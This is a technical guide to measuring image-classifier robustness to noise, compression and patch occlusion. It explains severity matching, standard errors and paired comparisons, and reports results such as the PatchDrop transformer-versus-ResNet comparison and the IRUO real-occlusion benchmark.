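Clipping weakens strong noise, and it also means that the noise reduces contrast as well as adding speckles. A black pixel can only get lighter, so at σ = 0.38 black areas have an average value of about 0.15. White areas darken in the same way.

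A common measure of the total change is the mean squared error, the average of (x′ − x)² over all pixels and channels. For noise without clipping, it equals σ².

### Saving the images as JPEGs

Storing corrupted images as JPEGs adds a second corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge that the ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) object in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* that the compression "alters the corruptions applied to the raw pixels".

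Measurements in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* suggest that nearly half of the noise, measured by squared error, is missing from the ImageNet-C files. Noise with σ = 0.08 should give a squared error of 0.0064, or slightly less after clipping. The measured error at this σ works out at about 0.0062 in the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, which comes as uncompressed arrays, but only about 0.0035 in the ImageNet-C files.

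The likely reason is that JPEG compression partly denoised the images by storing colour at a lower resolution than brightness. If it averages colour over blocks of two by two pixels, as it usually does, this step alone leaves about 59% of the squared error of independent colour noise, or 0.0037.

Compression can also change the apparent benefit of a training method. Lopes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images, then tested it on the released files and on a version of 12 corruptions without the extra compression. Noise training lowered the mean corruption error, compared with ordinary training, by about 2% on the released files and 10% on the uncompressed ones. When they left out the noise corruptions, the improvement was about 1% in both cases. The two versions don't contain the same set of corruptions, but the results suggest that compression mainly distorted the noise scores.

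The simplest way to avoid effects from file compression is to corrupt each image in memory just before the model receives it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) did this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* because compression can affect results, especially for corruptions with fine detail. A tester who has to save the images can use PNG, which loses nothing beyond rounding pixel values to 256 levels.

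### Matching by squared error

One way to match two corruptions is to give them the same mean squared error. For Gaussian noise this is σ². For a mask with coverage c and fill value v, it is

c · (d² + (μ − v)²)

where μ is the mean of the pixel values and d their standard deviation. Suppose that μ = 0.45 and d = 0.25, plausible values for photographs on a scale of 0 to 1. Masking half of the image with the mean colour gives an error of 0.5 × 0.0625 = 0.031. Masking it with black gives 0.5 × (0.0625 + 0.2025) = 0.133, more than four times as much, although both masks hide the same pixels.

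Estimating the error from down-up sampling requires assuming how much of an image's variance lies in its fine detail. In an idealised image, every octave, or doubling of spatial frequency, holds an equal share of the variance. A 224-pixel image has about 6.8 octaves, from 1 cycle across its width to 112. Fourfold down-up sampling removes the top two, from 28 to 112 cycles, which hold 2/6.8, or about 29%, of the variance. For a total variance of 0.0625, the error is 0.29 × 0.0625 = 0.018.

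The σ that matches each corruption is the square root of its error:

| Corruption | Mean squared error | Matching σ |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold down-up sampling | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| Half of the image masked with the mean colour | 0.031 | 0.18 |
| Half of the image masked with black | 0.133 | 0.36 |

These estimates ignore clipping, which makes little difference to the first two. But noise with σ = 0.36 has an error of only about 0.08 after clipping, and σ has to be roughly 0.55 for the error to reach 0.133.

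Measurements on real photographs support the formula for masks better than the one for down-up sampling. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, patches covering 30% of ImageNet images gave an error of about 0.066, while the formula with a black fill gives 0.080. The paper does not include down-up sampling, but its mildest motion blur, which smears detail in one direction, gave an error of 0.004. The figure of 0.018 for down-up sampling is therefore probably several times too high for real photographs, which have less fine detail than the idealised image. If the true error were 0.004, the matching σ would be about 0.065 instead of 0.14, so a tester should measure the error on the actual test images.

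Sampling factors and σ values also don't carry over between datasets. A 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image spans only four octaves of spatial frequency, so in the idealised case fourfold down-up sampling removes half of its variance instead of 29%.

Equal squared error means an equal total change in pixel values, regardless of where the change falls or what it destroys. Three conditions in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* happen to have almost the same error, about 0.0035. The accuracy figures are for a classifier built on CLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned web images. The classifier labelled 70% of the clean ImageNet images correctly.

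| Corruption | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Patches covering 2% of the image | 65% |
| Gaussian noise, mildest level | 54% |
| JPEG compression, strongest level | 24% |

The patches cause large errors in a few pixels and leave the rest unchanged, while heavy compression causes small errors in nearly every pixel, which remove detail the classifier needs.

The noise level that matches a given loss of resolution can also differ between models. *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening* (Oleszkiewicz, Makino et al., 2020) applied several corruptions to mammograms and compared each with Gaussian noise of the same average squared error. One corruption was low-pass filtering, the step of down-up sampling that removes detail. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one network scored 0.77 with the filter and 0.78 with the matched noise, while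 a second scored 0.87 with the filter and 0.77 with the noise.

### Matching by coverage or human accuracy

Matching coverage means that two masks hide the same area, so it works for comparing patches with stripes. It doesn't account for whether the hidden area contains the object, and it can't be extended to down-up sampling or noise. Noise changes nearly every pixel, so its coverage would be close to 100% at any σ. Fourfold down-up sampling discards 94% of the pixel values, but people can often still recognise the picture, which they rarely can when 94% of it is black.

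Human accuracy is a more meaningful standard. The tester shows people down-up sampled and noisy images at several strengths and, for each type, picks the strength at which they get, say, 75% right. The two sets of images then have the same amount of recognisable content left, and the tester also learns when an image no longer supports its label.

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected this kind of data from 7,718 people for 14 corruptions. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The corruptions include noise and blur but not patches, stripes or down-up sampling, so matching the four families requires a new experiment. The results will depend on the viewing time and the categories.

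Distortions that affect people equally may still differ in their effect on models. Shen and colleagues found that four kinds of noise affected people in nearly the same way, but models did better under heavy uniform noise, in which all values within a range are equally likely, than under heavy Gaussian noise.

### Matching by a reference model

The last option is to choose a classifier and adjust every corruption until the classifier makes the same number of errors on each. Mintun and colleagues built a new set of ten corruptions this way, choosing the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would have about the same error rate as on ImageNet-C. Its error rate was 57.7% on the new set and 58.1% on ImageNet-C.

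They matched only the averages. The network's error on individual corruptions ranged from 32% to 85%, so comparing two particular corruptions would require matching them one at a time.

Other models' error rates then show whether the same corruptions are relatively easier or harder for them than for the reference model. A vision transformer had an error rate of 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on the new set. A ResNet-50 trained on images with patches of noise had an error rate of 49.3% on ImageNet-C and 56.6% on the new set, which suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to corruptions like those in ImageNet-C.

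The method's weakness is that the scale depends on the reference model's quirks. ResNet-50 sometimes mistakes scattered black squares for a crossword puzzle. A tester who uses it as the reference will therefore choose a low coverage for the squares, and any model without this quirk will look unusually good at occlusion. Using two or three reference models shows how much the choice of reference matters.

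The mean corruption error also relies on a reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each model's errors by dividing them by those of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. This scaling doesn't change how badly the images are damaged. If a corruption is so strong that every model is close to guessing, dividing by AlexNet's errors can't reveal differences between them.

For comparing models across families, matching by a reference model is usually most practical, as long as the reference isn't one of the models being compared. Squared error is worth reporting too, because anyone can recompute it from the images.

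### Severity levels and whole curves

Many benchmarks number their severities from 1 to 5, but each corruption has its own list of settings, so "severity 3" noise and "severity 3" pixelation are not necessarily of comparable strength. In yamle's copy of the ImageNet-C code, severity 3 noise has σ = 0.18 for images of ImageNet size and 0.08 for those of CIFAR-10 size. Severity 3 pixelation shrinks the larger images to 40% of their width and the smaller ones to 85%.

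Severity levels aren't comparable across kinds of noise either. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly reduced CLIP's accuracy from severity 3 on, but shot noise, which imitates the randomness of light reaching a camera, did so only from severity 4.

Calibrating corruption levels against the images can still leave some types much harder to classify than others. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* set the levels of six corruptions so that their squared errors would be similar. At severity 3, all six errors were between about 0.015 and 0.023, but the CLIP-based classifier got 60% right with a patch over part of the image and only 35% with randomly scattered dead pixels. The paper includes a warning that equal levels don't mean equal difficulty across types.

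A tester can check whether the severity levels rise properly within one corruption. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of systems that detect people in aerial photographs, assigns each corruption a measurable image statistic that must move steadily in one direction as severity increases. The check averages this statistic over the same 20 images for every corruption, so the statistic may still move the wrong way for an individual image.

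Testing at a single level can also give the wrong ranking of models, because the ranking can change with the level. Shen and colleagues tested two sizes of the same vision transformer under uniform noise. The larger one was more accurate until the noise had removed about 80% of the visual information, by a standard measure of image quality. Beyond that point, it was much less accurate than the smaller one.

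Five severity levels don't always cover a corruption's full range. On the nine ImageNet-C corruptions they examined, Shen and colleagues found that the benchmark's images covered only 33% to 59% of the range from no visible change to complete loss. For Gaussian noise, the benchmark had almost no images in the milder half of the range. Testing the whole range reversed the ranking of two ResNet-50s with different training.

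A whole curve of accuracy against coverage, k or σ is therefore better for each corruption. It should run from the clean image to the point where accuracy is close to guessing. Equal steps in the setting can leave gaps. When Shen and colleagues drew settings evenly from the full range for shot noise, they got few images with mild damage because the noise grew so quickly. Multiplying the setting at each step, as in σ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, spreads the points more usefully.

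A tester who has whole curves often doesn't need to match the strengths of different corruptions. The noise curves rank the models by how well they withstand noise, and the patch curves do the same for patches. The tester can compare these two rankings without deciding which noise level σ is as bad as a black square.

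## How to repeat, average and score the runs

Every point on an accuracy curve is an estimate. Repeating the experiment with new random squares would move the point and might close or reverse a small gap between two models. How far the point could move depends on the number of images, the number of runs and how the tester draws the masks.

### Masks, images and training seeds

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 70% of 1,000 photographs, each with a black square in a random position. That figure depends partly on where the squares landed, which photographs were used and random variation in the model's training.

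The tester repeats the run with the same model and photographs but moves the squares, to see how much their positions mattered. The squares may now cover a dog's head that was visible in the first run. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so without random masks or noise a second run would only reproduce the first.

The photographs are a sample too, and another thousand photographs might be easier to classify. Testers can rarely collect a second test set, but they can use the differences among the images they have to estimate how much the score would vary between test sets.

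The training seed determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training images, so training again with a new seed gives a copy that makes somewhat different mistakes. Testing several copies shows whether a result holds for the training method or only for one copy.

Not every test needs all three. A company checking the one classifier it plans to install can ignore other training seeds. A researcher who claims that vision transformers withstand stripes better than convolutional networks must include them, because the claim is about kinds of model rather than two trained models.

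### The standard error of mean accuracy

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the error of an average score for language models, which may answer the same question differently each time. The derivation also applies to a classifier tested with random masks.

1. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model labels image i correctly under a random mask. An easy image might have pᵢ = 0.98 and a hard one 0.2.
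2. A single answer on image i is either right (1) or wrong (0), so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If each of R runs uses a fresh mask, the average of the R answers has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/R.
3. Images also differ from one another. Call the variance of pᵢ across images B (between images), and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) across images W (within images). The R-run average for a randomly chosen image then has a variance of B + W/R.
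4. Averaging over n independent images divides this by n.

The variance of the mean accuracy is therefore

B/n + W/(nR)

and its square root is the standard error. About 95% of the time, the true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one.

For a model with an accuracy of 0.70, the variance between images (B) and the variance between runs on the same image (W) always add up to 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Suppose that B is 0.15 and W is 0.06. With 1,000 images, one run has a standard error of √(0.21/1,000), or 1.45 percentage points. Five runs reduce it to 1.27 points. More runs cannot bring it below √(0.15/1,000), or 1.22 points, because they average out the variation from random masks but reuse the same images.

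Adding new images reduces the standard error much more than repeating runs on the same images. One run on 5,000 images takes as much computing as five runs on 1,000, and its standard error would be only 0.65 points. A tester with unused test images should use them before repeating any.

Repeated runs also look more precise than they are. In this example, the accuracies of single runs would have a standard deviation of √(0.06/1,000), or about 0.8 points. Many people would divide this by √5 to get an error of 0.35 points for the five-run average, which is less than a third of the correct 1.27. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises language-model tests for this mistake, since the spread between runs on the same questions does not measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

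Another mistake is to treat the 5,000 answers as coming from 5,000 different images, which gives a standard error of 0.65 points. The correct method is to average the five results for each image, then divide the standard deviation of the 1,000 averages by √1,000.

Two runs are enough to estimate W, which is half the share of images that the model gets right in one run and wrong in the other. A W of 0.06 means that 12% of the images switch between right and wrong. If only 1% switch, further runs are not worth doing.

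If the tester gives each image one random mask and reuses it in every run, the standard error stays at 1.45 points however many runs there are. The classifier then gets each image right every time or wrong every time, so W falls to 0 but B rises to 0.21.

### One mask for all images

The formula assumes that each image gets its own mask. If all images in a run share one mask, the random effect of its position does not average out across images.

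Let M be the variance in accuracy from one mask to another, measured over a very large set of images. M is part of W, and with shared masks the variance of the mean becomes

B/n + M/R + (W − M)/(nR)

The middle term doesn't contain n, so adding images can't reduce it. Suppose that accuracy varies between masks with a standard deviation of 3 points, which makes M 0.0009. On the same 1,000 images, the standard errors in percentage points are:

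| Runs | A fresh mask for each image | One mask for all images in a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 1.22 | 1.22 |

With 50,000 images and five runs, the standard error is 0.18 points if each image gets a fresh mask and 1.35 points if all images in a run share one mask. The larger test set barely reduces the error if the tester draws only five masks.

Testers sometimes share a mask on purpose. Naseer and colleagues applied the same PatchDrop mask to every image when they averaged a transformer's attention maps, because the maps would otherwise not line up. For accuracy, a tester who has shared masks should calculate a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between results that share a mask. Miller describes the method for reading tests in which several questions refer to one passage. On one such test, the clustered standard error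 was three times as large as the ordinary one.

### How much the training seed matters

The training seed affects a classifier's true accuracy on clean images less than it affects the score on a particular test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The best and worst copies differed by 1.4 points on the test set, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. Jordan then split the test images into two halves and found that the top quarter of copies on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points, so most of their lead on the first half was luck. The standard deviation of the copies' true accuracy was about 0.03 points.

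Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, likewise found that starting weights were not the main source of random variation. They changed one random element of training at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks that included CIFAR-10. Redrawing the data caused the most variance, generally more than twice as much as the starting weights. The choice of training settings, such as the learning rate, caused about as much as the starting weights. They therefore recommend varying as many of these elements as possible instead of only the starting weights.

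*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) tested 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training seed, using several ImageNet-C corruptions at their highest severity.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
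| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies differ in how well they handle lost resolution. At an accuracy of 19.7%, the standard error for 50,000 images is only 0.18 points, so the choice of test images can't explain the spread in pixelated accuracy. The copies' clean accuracy gave little indication of which would do well. If someone trains one copy each of two designs and finds a 3-point gap on pixelated images, the training seeds alone could account for it.

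Jordan found the same pattern with 1,000 copies of a smaller ResNet trained on ImageNet. The standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same classes. The reason is unknown. The variation can be much larger for certified robustness, a form of adversarial robustness defined as the share of images for which a proof guarantees that no small change will alter the answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 points in this share across ten seeds.

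If accuracy varies between copies with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, this variation gives the average of five copies a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the average of ten about 0.8. Testing with more images or masks cannot reduce this error.

### Two protocols compared

Naseer and colleagues tested their models on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For random PatchDrop, they reported the mean of five runs. They ran the salient and non-salient versions only once, because the ranking of the squares determines the mask and a second run would have been identical.

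With so many images, the extra runs probably added little precision. If B and W were as in the example above and every image had its own mask, the standard error would be 0.20 points for one run and 0.18 for the average of five. Both are tiny compared with the differences between models. But the five runs used the same trained models, so they don't measure how much the results would vary with the training seed.

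Each experiment in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* ran ten times, each time with a model trained from new starting weights and, where the corruption was random, a newly corrupted test set. The paper gives 95% bootstrap intervals. To make one from ten accuracies, a program draws ten values from them at random, allowing repeats, and averages the draws. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. With only ten accuracies, such intervals tend to be slightly too narrow.

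For a black square covering 36% of the image, networks without the paper's added internal noise had a mean accuracy of 46%, with an interval of 44% to 48%. This implies a standard deviation of roughly 3 points between the ten trials. The test set, Fashion-MNIST, has 10,000 images, so if each image had its own square, chance variation in the squares can account for at most 0.5 points. Most of the spread would then come from differences between the trained networks, which would not have shown up in five runs of one network.

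All ten trials used the same test photographs, so the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of images. That uncertainty adds at most another 0.5 points here, but it would matter with only a few hundred images. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) reports means and standard deviations over five seeds and states that such figures are not "formal uncertainty quantification".

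### Giving every model the same masks

When the aim is to compare two models, the error that matters is that of the difference between their scores. It is usually smaller if both models get the same images with the same masks, because an image that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Miller gives the formula

SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B )

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on individual images. For two models with standard errors of 1.45 points each, separate test sets (ρ = 0) give an error of 2.05 points for the difference. If the models share a test set and ρ is 0.5, the error is 1.45.

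For a single run, the tester can get the same result by counting the images that only one model classifies correctly. Suppose that, out of 1,000 masked images, model A alone is right on 120 and model B alone is right on 90. A leads by 30 images, or 3 percentage points. The standard error is √(120 + 90 − 30²/1,000) images, which is 14.5 images or 1.45 points. The lead is just over two standard errors, so it is probably real. An unpaired comparison, with a standard error of 2.05 points, would have been inconclusive.

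Testing both models on the same photographs brings much of this benefit. Using the same masks adds to it, because a square that covers a dog's head then puts both models at a disadvantage.

The simplest way to share masks is to compute the random seed instead of storing it. *ROSE-SAM3* derives its noise seed from a base seed and the image's file path, so each image always gets the same noise, regardless of the model or the order in which images load. If there are several runs, the seed should also depend on the run number, or every run will use the same noise.

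Pairing can make repeated runs more useful. It cancels much of the variance between images, so the randomness of the masks may account for a larger share of what remains. In Wang's example of a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest significant difference between two models was 11 points without pairing or averaging, 8 points with either one alone, and 2 to 4 points with both.

The clean and corrupted versions of an image also form a pair. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* runs every photograph through each model twice, once clean and once corrupted. If a model's answers change from right to wrong on 150 of 1,000 images and from wrong to right on 20, accuracy drops by 13 points, with a standard error of 1.2 points. Comparing only the two overall accuracies would hide the 20 images that the model classified correctly only when they were corrupted.

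Training seeds can't be paired across designs, because the same seed doesn't affect a convolutional network and a transformer in the same way. The tester has to average the scores of several copies of each design, trained with different seeds.

### Accuracy drop, retained accuracy and corruption error

The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on corrupted images, in percentage points. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "robustness gap". Retained accuracy is accuracy on corrupted images divided by clean accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 70% drops 20 points and retains 78%. One that falls from 50% to 35% drops 15 points but retains 70%, so the two scores can rank models differently.

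Mean corruption error, the ImageNet-C score that uses AlexNet as its reference, starts from a separate figure for each corruption. If E(s, c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and E_ref(s, c) is AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_ref(s, c)

with both sums over the five severities. The mean corruption error is the average of CE(c) over all corruption types. Lower is better. ResNet-50's 76.7% means that its error rate is on average about three quarters of AlexNet's, and a model worse than AlexNet scores above 100%. Dividing by the reference keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

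Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on clean images from its errors on corrupted ones. It measures how much corruption increases a model's error, rather than the total error measured by the ordinary version.

The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) tested models and people on photographs of objects behind real obstructions. The table compares two vision transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B, with people. The last column divides each error rate on the heavily occluded objects by the 44.6% error rate of VGG-16, an older convolutional network.

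| | Accuracy, nothing hidden | Accuracy, over half hidden | Accuracy drop | Retained accuracy | Error relative to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 67.4% | 61.4% | 6.0 points | 91% | 87% |
| Swin-B | 91.8% | 74.4% | 17.4 points | 81% | 57% |
| People | 94.7% | 80.0% | 14.7 points | 84% | 45% |

ViT-B is the most robust of the three by accuracy drop or retained accuracy, ahead of people, but it also gives the most wrong answers at both levels. Its accuracy has less room to fall because it already misclassifies a third of the unobstructed objects. Relative corruption error would also rank ViT-B first, since for one corruption at one severity it is the accuracy drop divided by a constant. Ordinary corruption error ranks people first and ViT-B last.

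ViT-B's small drop is also uncertain. Each level has only 184 images, and the photographs differ between levels because the obstructions are real and can't be removed. The standard error of the 6-point drop is therefore about 5 points, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 16 points. Swin-B's 13-point lead on heavily occluded objects is more certain, with a standard error of at most about 5 points if the two models tend to misclassify the same images.

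The right score for choosing a classifier to use on damaged pictures is plain accuracy on those pictures. The accuracy drop and retained accuracy help explain where a model's errors come from, but low clean accuracy improves both scores, so they shouldn't appear without it. Even mean corruption error can hide a change in clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues' training method lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 72.4%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%.

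### Floor effects

Accuracy should stop falling at about chance level, once a corruption has destroyed everything the model can use. In Naseer and colleagues' test, ResNet-50 was at the chance level of 0.1% with half of the squares blacked out, so blacking out more couldn't have lowered its score. A second model at 0.1% would look equally robust even if it had reached chance with far fewer squares blacked out, so telling such models apart requires milder severities.

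The floor also limits the accuracy drop. A model with a clean accuracy of 60% can't lose more than 60 points, while one with 90% can. Retained accuracy has a different problem on datasets with few classes. On CIFAR-10, a model with a clean accuracy of 95% that has been reduced to guessing still "retains" 10.5%. Subtracting the chance level g corrects for this:

(corrupted accuracy − g) / (clean accuracy − g)

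A ten-class model that falls from 90% to 30% retains 33% by the simple formula and 25% by the corrected one.

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* sets its highest severity so that accuracy falls clearly but stays above chance, which avoids a floor effect. Very mild severities cause a ceiling effect, because every model scores close to its clean accuracy.

### What averages hide

An average over severities can hide where two models' accuracy curves cross. If model A scores 80%, 70%, 60%, 30% and 10% at five increasing severities and model B scores 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40%, both average 50%, but A is better for light damage and B for heavy damage.

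An average over corruption types can hide near-total failure on one of them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, three classifiers averaged 27%, 35% and 32% accuracy over ten corruptions of ImageNet at the highest severity. Their accuracy was only 5% to 9% under Gaussian noise, but 47% to 54% under patches.

The result also depends on how many corruptions of each type go into the average. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* combines five corruptions into one "corruption mean": Gaussian noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression, and cutout (a form of patch occlusion). If all five are weighted equally, a model that scores 80% on the first four and 30% on cutout has the same mean as one that scores 70% on all five.

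*Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (Dai and Berleant, 2021) reports the minimum, maximum and mean accuracy over 69 test sets, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The minimum is useful because it shows the worst failure. Like retained accuracy, the coefficient of variation can make a less accurate model look better. Across Kassaw and colleagues' three levels of occlusion, it is 4% for ViT-B and 9% for Swin-B, although Swin-B is more accurate. Dai and Berleant therefore use it only together with mean accuracy.

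### What to report

A report on a corruption test should state:

- the number of test images, runs and training seeds;
- whether each image had its own mask or noise, and whether all models got the same ones;
- clean accuracy, the chance level, and accuracy for each corruption at each severity;
- the standard error or interval, and whether it covers new masks, new images, new training seeds or a combination of these;
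- for a comparison between models, the paired difference and its standard error;
- for any combined score, its formula, its reference model and the results that went into it.

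## What patch occlusion does to accuracy

Covering half of a photograph with black squares can lower a classifier's accuracy by a few percentage points or eliminate nearly all of it. In the best-known demonstration, Naseer and colleagues ran PatchDrop on ResNet-50 and several families of vision transformers in 2021. One family, DeiT, uses the original vision transformer's design but is trained only on ImageNet, with heavy random changes to the training images. The small version, DeiT-S, has 22 million parameters, close to ResNet-50's 23 million.

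With half of the squares blacked out at random, ResNet-50 classified 0.1% of the images correctly, which is chance level, while DeiT-S classified 70% correctly. The larger DeiT-B scored 75.5% at this coverage and 81.7% on whole images. It scored 37% when only about 20 of the 196 squares remained visible. Other convolutional networks did little better than ResNet-50. RegNetY, a newer design, was somewhat more robust, but all three versions scored well below DeiT-T, a transformer with about a fifth of ResNet-50's parameters.

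Naseer and colleagues also measured how much the masks changed the final summary of an image that each network uses to pick a label. The table gives the average correlation between the summaries of the whole image and the masked one, where 1 means no change. ViT-L is a large version of the original vision transformer, and T2T-24 is a transformer that builds its tokens in several steps.

| Model | 25% masked | 50% masked | 75% masked |
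|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| T2T-24 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

T2T-24, the weakest transformer in the comparison, kept as much of its summary with three quarters of the image masked as ResNet-50 did with one quarter masked.

The transformers also kept their lead when the masks targeted the object or the background. DeiT-B's accuracy was 68.1% with one kind of targeted mask and 71.3% with the other, but the paper labels the two inconsistently, so it is unclear which score is which. Each mask removed half of the foreground information. Half of that information can lie in as little as 10% of the pixels, so a mask over the less informative pixels may cover the other 90%. An accuracy of around 70% on such images would be nearly twice what DeiT-B scored with 90% of the squares masked at random.

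### Attention to the visible squares

Naseer and colleagues attribute the transformers' robustness to self-attention. A convolutional filter processes a black square and its edges like any other part of the picture. Self-attention weights depend on the content of the tokens, so a token that encodes a black square can receive a weight close to zero, which leaves more weight for the visible tokens.

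The attention maps are consistent with this explanation. When every validation image had the same mask, DeiT-B's early layers attended to the whole image, while its later layers concentrated on the visible squares.

In another test, Naseer and colleagues shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-by-224 image, where it filled 64 tokens and left 132 black. DeiT-S got 62.9% right on average and ResNet-50 only 5.4%, so ResNet-50 can fail even when no part of the object is covered. Attention could explain the gap, but so could two other differences. The object appears at little more than half its usual size, and ResNet-50 averages its final features over the whole image, including the black area.

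The maps show where attention goes, but not that the change in attention keeps accuracy high. The explanation is also hard to apply to Swin, a transformer that limits attention to small windows that shift between layers. Swin averages all its tokens instead of collecting information in an extra one. It was still far more robust than ResNet-50 under PatchDrop, so robustness can't require a direct connection between every pair of tokens.

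ResNet-50's errors under occlusion also seem to start early in the network. When Naseer and colleagues set a random quarter of the values entering its first stage to zero, accuracy fell to 0.14%. Doing the same at the fourth and last stage left accuracy at 74%. Each late feature summarises a large part of the picture, so losing some removes less information, but the result still suggests that the early layers turn gaps into misleading patterns.

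### Squares that match the token grid

PatchDrop's squares line up with 16-pixel tokens, so most of the transformers in the test received each token either intact or completely black. This should make the black tokens easy to ignore, an advantage that convolutional networks don't have.

Naseer and colleagues tested whether the transformers did better only because the masks lined up with their patch grid. They shifted the masks off the grid, used an 8-by-8 grid of 28-pixel squares, and blacked out single pixels at random. The transformers remained much more accurate than ResNet-50 in all three tests, so alignment can't explain the whole gap.

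Transformers did better when the masked squares were whole multiples of a token, as in a 7-by-7 grid of 32-pixel squares. ViT-L, the largest model, with over 300 million parameters, lost a lot of accuracy when the masks were shifted. Naseer and colleagues suggest that this may be due to its size or to its training, which lacked DeiT's heavy image augmentation.

The gap between the two kinds of model narrowed considerably with a 4-by-4 grid of 56-pixel squares. The paper attributes this to the large squares, which often remove every useful clue and make the task hard for any model. They also create fewer edges, which may have helped ResNet-50.

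### Real objects in the way

Black squares don't look much like the things that block objects in real scenes, such as fence posts or other animals. Kassaw and colleagues therefore built a test called Image Recognition Under Occlusion (IRUO) from videos in which objects block one another. They cropped individual objects from the frames and sorted them into 23 classes, such as tiger, parrot and fish. Each object is fully visible, up to half hidden, or more than half hidden. The test set has about 26,400 images, and no object appears in both the training and test sets.

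Kassaw and colleagues fine-tuned the 14 models, all pretrained on ImageNet, using only unoccluded IRUO images. The last column of the table shows a separate test in which they placed black boxes over fully visible objects.

| Model | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | Over half hidden | Over half hidden by a black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B with Mixup | 89.4% | 76.0% | 59.7% | 78.9% |
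| DeiT-B | 86.2% | 72.9% | 57.4% | 74.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.1% | 66.5% | 49.6% | 57.4% |
| ViT-B | 80.0% | 65.9% | 47.7% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 65.1% | 46.8% | 54.0% |
| VGG-16 | 75.5% | 60.9% | 43.0% | 51.8% |
| CompositionalNet | 66.7% | 50.8% | 32.1% | 46.4% |

Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images. ResNeXt-50, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks. CompositionalNet, designed to recognise occluded objects, was the least accurate model at every level of real occlusion. It had beaten ordinary convolutional networks in earlier work on a dataset of vehicles. Kassaw and colleagues think the results differ because IRUO has a greater variety of scenes and classes.

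Clean accuracy predicts accuracy under real occlusion well. Each of the 14 models lost between 29 and 35 percentage points from the first occlusion level to the last, although their clean accuracies ranged from 67% to 89%. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that no model has an advantage specific to occlusion, and that improving clean accuracy is one way to improve accuracy on occluded objects. The transformers do slightly better when measured by retained accuracy, which was 67% for Swin-B with Mixup and 59% for ResNet-50.

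ViT-B lost 32 points of accuracy on the full test set, so it is less robust than it looked on the much smaller set that Kassaw and colleagues showed to people, where it lost only 6 points and seemed exceptionally robust.

Missing pixels account for only part of the 29 to 35 points. The three levels use different pictures, and heavily occluded objects tend to come from crowded scenes. If a dog stands in front of a cat, a classifier may name the dog and be marked wrong. If another cat stands in front, the classifier can get the right answer from the occluder. IRUO doesn't record which images have occluders like these. Crowding may be one reason most models did much worse with real occluders than with black boxes.

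### Models and people

For the comparison with people, Kassaw and colleagues chose 552 sharp, fairly large images, 184 from each level. Twenty people labelled 200 images each, so about seven people saw each image. They labelled each image by answering a series of questions that narrowed down the class. Kassaw and colleagues excluded two participants who did consistently worse than others on the same images.

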